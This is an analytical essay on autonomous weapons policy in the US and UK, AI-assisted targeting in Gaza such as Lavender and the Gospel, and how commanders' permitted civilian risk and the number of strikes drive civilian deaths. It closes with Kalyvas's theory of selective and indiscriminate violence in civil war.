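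Britain's published wording is already looser than a rule that a person must always choose the target. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes a 2024 British defence publication that calls for "appropriate human oversight" and the Ministry of Defence's wider policy of "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. Britain could probably let a weapon select targets inside a small, closely watched area without changing either policy.

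The official's remark is a reason to expect that Britain would lose something by waiting for a person to decide. But an enemy's indifference does not make a machine better at telling soldiers from civilians or release Britain from the law of war. The risk to civilians still depends on how the weapon performs and what rules limit it.

### What the United States requires

American policy does not require a person to choose each target. The main policy document is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

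The word "appropriate" can be read in different ways. It might mean an officer's decision to switch on a ship's anti-missile gun, or approval of every shot by a drone that targets people in a town. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticized the revision for keeping this wording and missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text.

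According to the Department of Defense's summary, people who authorize or operate these weapons must also follow the law of war, safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement. The weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions. The 2012 text defined an "unintended engagement" to include collateral damage beyond what the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Under that definition, a weapon can fail even when its strike is lawful, if the commander set a stricter limit than the law does.

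The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes mines, cyber capabilities and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion probably covers much decision-support software, even when an officer does little more than confirm the targets it proposes.

Certain autonomous weapons must pass a special review. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made the process clearer, with a flowchart and a working group, but added no major new limits. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

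In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon promised to turn the armed forces into "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a report by NPR. Critics have objected that the memo dropped the phrase about human judgment, but that would not remove it from the directive, which the Pentagon was still citing in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a clearer sign of a new attitude in a January speech, when he argued that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

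In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter predicts that the pace of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use. It has new material on reducing civilian harm, but it acknowledges a need for clear ethical guidelines on AI without providing them.

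The Pentagon's public statements are more reassuring than either text. An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official cited Directive 3000.09 to support the claim that an operator "has always been in the loop". But the definitions in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) show that the directive also covers weapons that select their own targets. The officials may be describing present practice accurately, but the directive does not require the Pentagon to continue it.

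President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for faster adoption of AI, fewer "unnecessary barriers", rigorous testing, and the ability to monitor and correct systems. No update appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

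Nguyen and Horowitz assess the order separately in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy and thinks an update is sensible. He adds that everything depends on what the new text contains and whether people trust this White House to apply it. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, was more worried by the deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops and warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems.

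Congress could write the Pentagon's human-judgment requirement into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passed, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive, though it could still argue about what "appropriate" means.

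While the rewrite was pending, Hegseth pushed for faster fielding. In a memo of 28 September, he called for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information and told commanders to count delay as a risk (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The memo did not change the rules for using those weapons. Two days later he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would address a purchasing system that lags behind technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The target for the command to begin operating is October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

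### Who sets the limits, and who checks them

Early in 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic over who may decide what military AI is used for. Anthropic makes the Claude models and provided AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks. In contract talks in February, it insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

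The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts Hegseth's position that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred it from federal contracts. The June memorandum later turned part of his position into policy. It ordered agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on.

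A federal judge temporarily blocked the designation, according to Hoodline's *Trump Fast-Tracks Military AI, Vows It Will Not Trample Rights* (2026). By 1 October, C4ISRNET had reported that an appeals court upheld the designation. Later that month, Anthropic was seeking a rehearing before the full appeals court in Washington, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

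Rules of engagement come from commanders who answer to an elected government, and a supplier's contract terms would add a second set of limits from outside that chain of authority. But authority to use a weapon does not make it reliable, and only testing can settle Amodei's claim about reliability. In the Nguyen and Horowitz assessment, Nguyen notes that the June memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits.

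The case for machine selection depends on somebody testing these systems, watching them in use and enforcing the rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon builds AI. The GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 under way. Some of the ten identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help commanders make tactical decisions. The GAO compared the projects with six principles of "responsible AI" from a 2021 Pentagon memo, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

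Most of the projects had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, though some were still at an early stage. But four of the ten officials told the GAO that their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and six had identified risks in using the systems in operations. KJZZ reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to describe all 300, and the answers do not show that any weapon struck the wrong target. The three uncertain answers still matter because a commander who stops watching a weapon after deployment may not notice a rise in its error rate.

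The 2021 principles are also weaker than rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the people building these tools understood that the principles were important, but that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. The office that helps teach them is authorized to employ ten people. In February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with recommendations to address the shortage and to define the oversight office's responsibilities more clearly, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

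## The case that commanders' permissions matter more than the machine

Enforcing a rule of engagement protects civilians only to the extent that the rule limits harm to them. If an order lets officers risk twenty civilian lives to kill one low-ranking fighter, a machine that obeys it perfectly may still kill a great many people. Some writers therefore think the number of civilian deaths depends mostly on what commanders permit.

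Noah Sylvia, who studies military technology at RUSI, a London defence think tank, comes close to this view in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. He thinks AI could make targeting more careful, and that any failure of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices". Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, that the problem is what AI lets armed forces do. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told the same magazine that the technology is also a problem, but that people decide how to use it.

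Sylvia is writing about blame, not cause. A commander can deserve all the blame for deaths that would not have happened without his software. For civilians, the more important claim is that stricter permissions would save many more lives than better software would.

### The arithmetic of civilian deaths

Suppose an air force carries out N strikes, each aimed at one person. In a share e of them, that person is a misidentified civilian. Each strike also kills c bystanders on average. The expected number of civilian deaths is

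N(e + c)

In a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 strikes, with an error rate of 10% and one bystander death for every two strikes (c = 0.5), 600 civilians die, 100 through mistaken identity and 500 as bystanders. If commanders then accept more risk to bystanders and c rises to 5, the total becomes 5,100. Halving the error rate at that point would save 50 lives, while bringing c back to 0.5 would save 4,500.

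The calculation keeps the number of strikes fixed, so it assumes that the air force replaces each mistaken strike with one on a real fighter, whose family or neighbours die instead. If the air force cancels the 50 mistaken strikes without replacing them, it also spares the bystanders, and 300 people live. Better identification therefore saves more lives when commanders treat doubt as a reason not to strike, though still far fewer than the change in c.

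The formula also counts only one death per mistake, which suits a strike on a person better than a strike on a building. On 28 February 2026, American forces hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, argues that chatbots had nothing to do with the targeting and that human choices over many years led to the deaths. According to Newcastle University (2026), the Trump administration had by then dismantled almost all of the military's system for avoiding civilian casualties.

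American commanders did use AI elsewhere in the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that they relied on the Maven system to identify top-priority targets, and that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. An error rate of one in a thousand would mean about 13 strikes on the wrong target.

AI may affect the total mainly by raising N. An analyst who needs a week to research one target limits how many strikes an air force can make, and software that proposes a hundred targets a day removes that limit. If e and c stay the same, ten times as many strikes kill ten times as many civilians. Even a more accurate system could lead to more deaths if it increases the number of strikes enough.

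A civilian casualty threshold differs from c, since most strikes may kill fewer people than it allows and some kill more because the estimate was wrong. Commanders also affect c through the weapon they choose, the hour of the attack and whether they warn the residents.

### What the Israeli systems reportedly do

The war in Gaza that began in October 2023 is the best-documented test of the argument. Israel used Habsora, known in English as the Gospel, to propose buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the machine produced 100 targets in one day during the fighting of May 2021, up from a previous rate of 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cautions that these figures count targets produced and do not show an equal rise in strikes.

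A second system, Lavender, reportedly proposes people as targets. The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* how it learns from data on known individuals and scores everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on the probability that they belong, or are close, to an armed group. The military can set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a target. Lowering the threshold makes the list longer and probably less accurate, so the error rate depends partly on a human decision.

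Most of the public evidence about the Lavender system comes from Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use its lists. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male.

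The officers also said that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten. Ynet reports that the figure came from an intelligence unit's check of a random sample of the system's output, and that the military approved extensive use after the check found 90% accuracy. No outside body has audited the sample. The 10% may not equal e in the formula, since the military did not strike everyone on the list and human checks may have removed some mistakes. The error rate would also change with the share of militants in the population the software scanned.

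Abraham's sources described a third program, "Where's Daddy?", which tracks thousands of people at once. When one of them enters his family home, the program alerts a targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing. It has little effect on e, because somebody has already decided who the target is, but it raises c by directing the strike to where his family is likely to be. Abraham reports that 6,120 people, more than half of the dead in the first month, came from 1,340 families.

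Hamas's conduct also put bystanders at risk. Abraham's sources partly agreed with the military's complaint that Hamas hides among civilians, and said the group deliberately ran tunnels under hospitals and schools. But several said the army routinely chose to bomb suspects in homes where there was no military activity, partly because homes were easier to find.

The choice of bomb mattered as well. Three sources told Abraham that the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save more expensive weapons. According to TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*, one source said the army would leave a junior suspect alone if he lived in a high-rise, because hitting a single floor took a costlier bomb. If his building had only a few floors, the army was authorized to kill everyone inside.

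The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said analysts must examine each target independently, and officers assess the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also said that unguided bombs are standard in developed armed forces, that its aircraft release them with high precision, and that most of the munitions it used were guided.

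The two sides disagree less about speed. In an earlier statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the military acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, gives a more mixed picture of how officers used the software. It draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of whom spoke anonymously. Some officers said they confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units an entry in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. If the officers are right, the same database led to different error rates depending on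 what each unit accepted as proof.

### What commanders permitted after 7 October 2023

The evidence about permissions is firmer. The Times team reviewed dozens of military records and confirmed the orders with officers who knew their content. The military also acknowledged changing its rules of engagement.

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, with Hamas fighters still inside the country, Israel's high command gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike thousands of militants and sites that had never been a priority in earlier wars. They could now attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In previous wars with Hamas, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that they would hurt no civilians. The limit was sometimes five and rarely ten or more. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership changed the rules because it believed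 Israel's existence was at stake.

Strikes too close to sensitive sites such as schools and clinics still needed senior commanders' approval, which Kingsley reports they regularly gave. On a few occasions they also approved attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. The order of 7 October made "roof knocks" optional, and officers said these small warning strikes, which give residents time to leave, became rare.

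The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad, shows how these changes could lead to more deaths. In August 2014 the air force telephoned two of his neighbours and dropped a small projectile on his house before destroying it, and everybody escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 a jet bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting, killing him and 20 of his relatives, including a two-month-old baby. His identity was not in question, so better identification would not have saved his relatives.

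Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding about a decade earlier.

Testimony from unnamed veterans, again, makes a similar case in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in October 2026. Common Dreams' *Post-10/7 Rules Allowed Hundreds of Civilian Deaths to Kill Single Hamas Member* summarizes their account of the attack on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, on 31 October 2023. Planners knew he was in a tunnel under several large buildings but not which one he was under, so they brought down all the occupied buildings above it. They expected about 100 people to be killed or wounded. People at the top of the chain of command made each of these decisions, and the chief of staff approved the strike. One veteran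 later put the death toll at around 250.

The same testimony suggests that people could choose targets carelessly without Lavender. One veteran said reservists with no background in intelligence joined the office that picked targets, where they searched for the least important ones. He said anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook became a target.

Some of the testimony is weaker. *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary that Abraham co-directed, features 24 unnamed soldiers. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the filmmakers did not ask the military to respond. It adds that only one interviewee supports the film's claim that planners expected 500 civilian deaths in a strike on a single operative.

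### Estimates that were too low

A limit of 20 means little if planners cannot tell how many people are in a building. Early in the war, officers often had no time to watch a particular house and, according to 17 soldiers and officials, routinely used a simple model instead. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its pre-war level to estimate how many residents remained. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector.

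On 16 November 2023 Israel struck a house on the edge of Gaza City. It said it was trying to destroy a tunnel. The surrounding area was largely empty, so the model would have estimated that only a handful of people were left inside. But 52 members of the Malaka family were sheltering there, and two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The phone network had failed several hours earlier, so a check on the residents' phones might have found nobody.

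Starting in November, American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Eleven Israeli officers said that the military rarely tried to count dead civilians after a strike, which made it almost impossible to tell how wrong the estimates were. The model's errors complicate the case for permissions, because some of the deaths came from a bad calculation and might have happened under a lower limit too. A commander who set the limit at five could still have approved the strike on the Malaka house if he believed four people were inside. But commanders also chose to keep using the model and to attack too quickly for better checks.

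Israel later tightened its rules. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to its troops. By late January they needed it for nearly all such deadly strikes. The number of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May. Deaths slowed, but because the number of munitions and the permitted risk fell together, it is unclear how much difference the tighter limits made. The new rules did not end very deadly attacks on minor targets. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) cites an Israeli officer's off-the-record account of a strike in October 2024 that killed between 40 and 70 people to hit one spotter with binoculars. The army said publicly that the strike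 was precise and had hit Hamas fighters.

A later finding allows a rough comparison between deaths of bystanders and deaths from mistaken identity. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham's editor recalls his report on an internal Israeli database that implied 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians, or nearly five for each fighter. Suppose, unrealistically, that they all died in strikes on individuals, that every correct strike killed one fighter and that 10% of strikes hit the wrong person. Each strike would then have killed an average of about 4.3 bystanders and 0.1 misidentified civilians. For misidentified targets to make up a tenth of the civilian dead, the error rate would have to be about a third. Many people in fact died in ground fighting or in strikes on buildings, and the database may have missed some fighters, so the calculation shows only that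 bystanders probably far outnumbered people whom Israel had mistaken for militants.

The military told the Times that its forces had consistently followed the law in a war "hardly comparable" to others, and pointed to Hamas's tunnels and to Hamas fighters' efforts to hide among civilians. A ceiling of 20 is compatible with the military's claim to assess each strike individually, since officers must still judge whether a strike below the ceiling is proportionate. But Sylvia doubts that military lawyers could have examined every strike rigorously at that pace.

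### Whether the machine and the permissions can be separated

Abraham disputes the assumption, made in the argument so far, that the machine and the rules could each change without the other. He says that Israel could not have marked tens of thousands of people without AI, and one of his sources described the logic of the campaign as "quantity over quality". Rocket launchers, ammunition stores and tunnels gave the air force only a few hundred targets. If Hamas had 40,000 fighters, their homes would add 40,000 more. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who likewise argue that such systems serve to expand targeting, not to refine it.

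The arithmetic supports them up to a point, because N, the number of strikes, multiplies everything else. In another invented case, 300 strikes with an error rate of 10% and c at 0.5 kill 180 civilians. If software raises the number of strikes to 3,000 and the rules stay the same, 1,800 civilians die. If commanders loosen the rules and the number of strikes stays at 300, 1,530 die. If both change, 15,300 die. Most of those deaths occur only when the software and the looser rules are combined, so nobody can sensibly assign a fixed share to either.

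This seems to have happened in Gaza. Eleven officers and officials told the Times that the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and that intelligence officers then came under intense pressure to find more. Without software, they would have had to slow down or accept targets on even thinner evidence. A limit of 20 civilians for each junior fighter would have mattered much less if Israel had been able to find only a few hundred such fighters.

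Software can only propose targets, and somebody must permit the strikes. Israel already had the Gospel in May 2021, when it set tighter limits on civilian deaths and did not usually pursue junior fighters. Airwars' records of that war show nothing close to the killing of October 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 fighting lasted only eleven days, but it suggests that a machine able to produce a hundred targets a day need not lead to killing on the later scale. In the later war, a list of 37,000 names was useful because commanders had permitted the bombing of every low-ranking fighter.

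It is harder to say what Israel would have done without the software. A recent +972 investigation describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the bombing, according to a summary by Turkey's state broadcaster TRT Haber, *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*. Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, reported 1,500 targets hit, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that those were the approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly told him to flatten buildings with whatever he had, and the AI systems came into use after that.

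The account is second-hand and comes from a hostile outlet. If accurate, it can support either side. A leader who says he does not care about targets might have ordered heavy bombing without any software. Yet Halevi gave the shortage of approved targets as the reason for not striking more, and software that supplied thousands of new ones would have ended that shortage.

The objection therefore shows that commanders need to control N as well as c. A limit on expected deaths in each strike does not limit total deaths when software can keep adding targets. On the night of 8 October 2023, Israel's high command set a daily limit, allowing strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. That figure was very high, but it would have allowed only 25 strikes a day if each endangered 20 civilians, the full limit per strike. Military officials called the order a precaution meant to cap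 the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill. The high command removed the daily limit on 10 October, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

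## When armed forces kill selectively and when indiscriminately

A system such as Lavender gives an army the names of people to target. Armies without such names have often shelled or burned whole villages because somebody there helped the enemy. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas traces this difference to what an armed force knows about individuals. His theory covers violence meant to stop civilians from helping the other side, so it leaves out many deaths in war, including most bystander deaths. But it gives reasons to expect that an army with better information will kill more selectively, and it suggests why a command might see that as in its own interest.

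### How an army learns whom to kill

*The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2006) begins with irregular wars, which have no front lines. Insurgents live among civilians and dress like them, so soldiers rarely find them. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. Both sides rely on civilians for food, shelter and information, and each tries to stop them from helping its rival. Kalyvas calls such help defection.

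Killing some people deters others only if they believe they will be safe as long as they behave. Selective violence can give them that belief, but indiscriminate violence destroys it, because a villager who has done nothing is about as likely to die as one who hid a guerrilla. Joining the other side may even be safer than staying out of the war. In German-occupied Poland, resistance members often had better identity papers than other people, had rehearsed answers to police questions, and could count on the organization to hide them or help bribe an official. People outside the resistance often thought their innocence would protect them, but some died anyway.

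An armed force therefore has good reason to prefer selective violence, but it needs to know who has defected. Where it holds complete control, its own officials can watch the population. Elsewhere it depends on villagers to denounce one another, which they may do out of political conviction or over a private quarrel. Denouncing somebody is dangerous, because the victim's family can take revenge by naming the informer to the other side.

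Kalyvas describes the villager's choice with a simple inequality. Let x be the value the villager places on a local rival's death, y the cost of the villager's own death, and q the probability that the rival's family gets the villager killed in return. The villager denounces the rival only if

x > qy, or equivalently q < x/y

In Kalyvas's illustration, y is 100 and x is 33, so the villager will speak only if the chance of retaliation is below about one in three. An armed force can lower that chance by controlling the village well enough to keep the enemy's killers out. Greater control therefore brings it more information, at least until it controls the village so fully that nobody defects.

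A force without informers can still punish everyone in a place. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2004) argues that indiscriminate violence arises because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence. In one part of the occupied Soviet Union, Germany had fewer than 1,700 men to secure 43,000 square miles and more than 1,500 villages and collective farms. The German command told its officers to keep order with "suitable draconian measures" rather than ask for more troops. In Vietnam, an American adviser said forces in his province had fired half a million dollars' worth of howitzer shells at unobserved targets in a month. The province's whole budget for gathering intelligence was $300.

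Indiscriminate killing takes few resources, which explains why armies start it better than why they continue once the results are bad. Kalyvas expects armies to become more selective as a war goes on, and he finds this shift in many wars. The United States bombed and shelled South Vietnamese villages for years, then built the Phoenix programme to pursue individual members of the Viet Cong's organization. Even the German army in Greece became somewhat more selective. After its troops killed more than 1,300 villagers in December 1943, commanders received orders to look for the actual attackers before turning to reprisals. Only division commanders were now supposed to order reprisals, with clearance from the territorial commander, but in practice the officers on the spot usually still decided.

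Selective violence can kill many people. By one estimate, the Viet Cong selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 in about fifteen years. Selective violence can also be inaccurate, because people sometimes falsely denounce neighbours over personal grudges. Kalyvas argues that its deterrent effect depends less on accuracy than on whether the population believes the killers choose individuals for a reason. An army may therefore gain obedience even if it often kills the wrong people, as long as the population assumes the victims did something to provoke the killing.

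### Five zones of control

Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones according to who controls them, and predicts a different pattern of killing in each.

| Zone | Who controls it | Violence by the government | Violence by the insurgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government, fully | Little or none | Indiscriminate, if any |
| 2 | Mostly the government | Selective | Some, mostly indiscriminate |
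| 3 | Both sides equally | Little | Little |
| 4 | Mostly the insurgents | Some, mostly indiscriminate | Selective |
| 5 | The insurgents, fully | Indiscriminate, if any | Little or none |

In zone 1, government troops and officials move about safely day and night. Hardly anyone there dares to help the insurgents, so the government has few defectors to kill. The insurgents have no informers there, so if they want to hurt the population they must do it indiscriminately, for example by bombing a city.

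In zone 2 the government is stronger, but insurgents can still get in. Some residents help them, and others feel safe enough to report those who do. The government has both a motive to kill and the names of people to kill, so Kalyvas expects most of its selective violence here.

Kalyvas's most surprising prediction is that civilians will be fairly safe in zone 3, which is fiercely contested because the two sides are equally strong. Many people there help both sides, and each side wants to know who is helping the other. But nobody can protect informers, so everybody keeps quiet. Punishing the whole village would be foolish, because the enemy is nearby and ready to take in defectors.

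In zone 4 the insurgents have the informers and do most of the selective killing. In zone 5 they have full control and seldom need to kill. The government cannot send agents or police into a zone 5 village, but it can strike it with aircraft and artillery.

### How well the predictions hold

Kalyvas first tested the theory in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, treating each village as a separate case and reconstructing its civil war from interviews and court archives. Selective and indiscriminate violence each accounted for almost exactly half of the region's civilian deaths, although the best earlier history of the region had focused on indiscriminate massacres. Selective killings are easy to overlook because they happen one or two at a time.

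A much larger test, *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009), studied who killed civilians and where, using the Hamlet Evaluation System, a database in which the American military rated the security of South Vietnamese hamlets. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012), a review of later research, reports that the Viet Cong's selective violence was much more common in hamlets they mostly controlled than anywhere else. Their opponents bombed and shelled most heavily the hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled completely. Contested hamlets saw relatively little violence of either kind. This pattern fits zones 3, 4 and 5 well.

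The theory fits less well when one side is far stronger than the other. In *Violence and Control in Civil Conflict*, Bhavnani, Miodownik and Choi (2011) tested it with detailed local data on violence in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza from 1987 to 2005. When they combined both sides' violence, selective violence was more frequent and more intense in areas of dominant but incomplete control, as Kalyvas predicts. When they separated the two sides, only the Palestinian violence followed the theory. Israel used selective violence more often where Palestinians had greater control, although on Kalyvas's account it should have had few informers there. Where Israel's own control was incomplete, its violence was less selective than the theory implies. Bhavnani and colleagues attribute the pattern to Israel's much greater power and better information, and to the split between rival Palestinian factions.

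Kalyvas's review describes a similar exception in Colombia. Gonzalo Vargas studied the city of Barrancabermeja, where right-wing paramilitaries took neighbourhoods from two rebel groups. Their violence became more selective over time, as Kalyvas would expect. But they also killed selectively in neighbourhoods that the rebels almost controlled, because they got their information mainly from rebels who had changed sides and did not have to rely on frightened residents.

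Distance still seems to matter in most insurgencies. Schutte (2017), in *Geographic Determinants of Indiscriminate Violence in Civil Wars*, tested whether violence becomes more indiscriminate as armed groups operate further from their centres of power. In data on individual events in 11 insurgencies, he found that distance accounted for much of the pattern. He argues that a force far from home loses the ability to tell the enemy's helpers from innocent people. Distance is only a rough measure of that ability, since troops far from their base may also behave differently because they have fewer supplies or are in more danger.

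*Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) raises a more basic problem with these tests. Kalyvas treats the level of control as given when an armed group decides whether to use violence, but groups partly choose how much control to have. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, for example, a government militia ruled by day and the Viet Cong collected taxes at night, and both sides tolerated the arrangement. A group that expects to manage civilians easily by killing a few of them has less reason to fight for full control, so it may settle for sharing a village. If so, partial control and selective killing occur together partly because the same groups choose both, and a simple comparison of zones overstates how much partial control itself leads to killing.

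### Can surveillance replace local control?

The Israeli and Colombian cases show that an armed force can learn names without controlling the neighbourhood. In an unpublished 2012 paper that Kalyvas discusses, Rex Douglass found that the South Vietnamese government also gathered intelligence in contested and rebel-held areas, where villagers should have been too afraid to talk. Places that gave more information suffered more selective violence and less indiscriminate violence. Douglass suggests that the threat of random attack, including bombing, itself pushed people to inform.

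Digital surveillance needs less cooperation. In *Repression Technology* (2020), Anita Gohdes used software to classify records of killings in the Syrian civil war as targeted or untargeted, and compared them with internet access in different parts of the country. Areas with more access saw more targeted killing by the regime, while areas with little access saw more indiscriminate violence. She argues that the government could monitor people online, particularly in areas it did not fully control, and lost this source of names when it cut the connection.

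Her finding suggests that surveillance can provide some of the information a government would otherwise get from informers. It does not show that a lack of information causes indiscriminate shelling, because a government that has already decided to shell a town may cut off the internet beforehand. The Syrian government also used its better information to choose which opponents to kill, so "targeted" does not imply restraint.

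A simple model helps to show what changes when information no longer depends on control. Kikuta and colleagues reduce Kalyvas's argument to a choice by an armed group that knows somebody is trying to defect and has a suspect. If it lets the suspect go, the defection succeeds whether or not the suspect was guilty, and the group loses s, the damage from leaked information. If it kills the real defector, it prevents that loss. If it kills the wrong person, the defector still gets away, so the group loses s and also pays a penalty c, such as anger at home or abroad. Let p be the probability that it has the right person. Killing costs the group less than releasing the suspect when

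p > c/(s + c)

If the penalty for killing an innocent person is a quarter of the damage from a defector, the group will kill a suspect once the chance of guilt exceeds one in five. If the penalty equals the damage, the group will kill only once the suspect is more likely guilty than not.

Kikuta and colleagues assume that p equals the group's share of control, as Kalyvas's theory implies. But an army that monitors phones from the air could have a fairly high p even in a town where it has no soldiers, and the inequality suggests that it would start killing individuals there. Civilians are better off under surveillance only if the army would otherwise have shelled the town rather than left it alone.

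When a high command permits a large number of mistakes, it lowers the model's penalty, c, for the officers below it, and they will act on worse information. A more accurate machine and a more tolerant command would both increase the number of people killed, but only the more tolerant command would increase the share who were innocent.

An army also learns less from phone data than it could from a good informer. An informer might know that a man carried ammunition to the insurgents on Tuesday, while call records may show only that he often speaks to someone who did, perhaps a cousin or his dentist. An army that strikes everyone whose contacts look like a militant's is choosing individuals, but it chooses many of them by association, which is close to what Kalyvas means by indiscriminate.

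### Does indiscriminate violence backfire?

If indiscriminate killing helps the enemy, a command has a selfish reason to prevent it, even without legal pressure. Kalyvas thinks such killing usually does help the enemy, but that this depends on whether the insurgents can protect civilians. Civilians will turn to the insurgents if they can find safety with them, but may submit to whoever is killing them if nobody can protect them.

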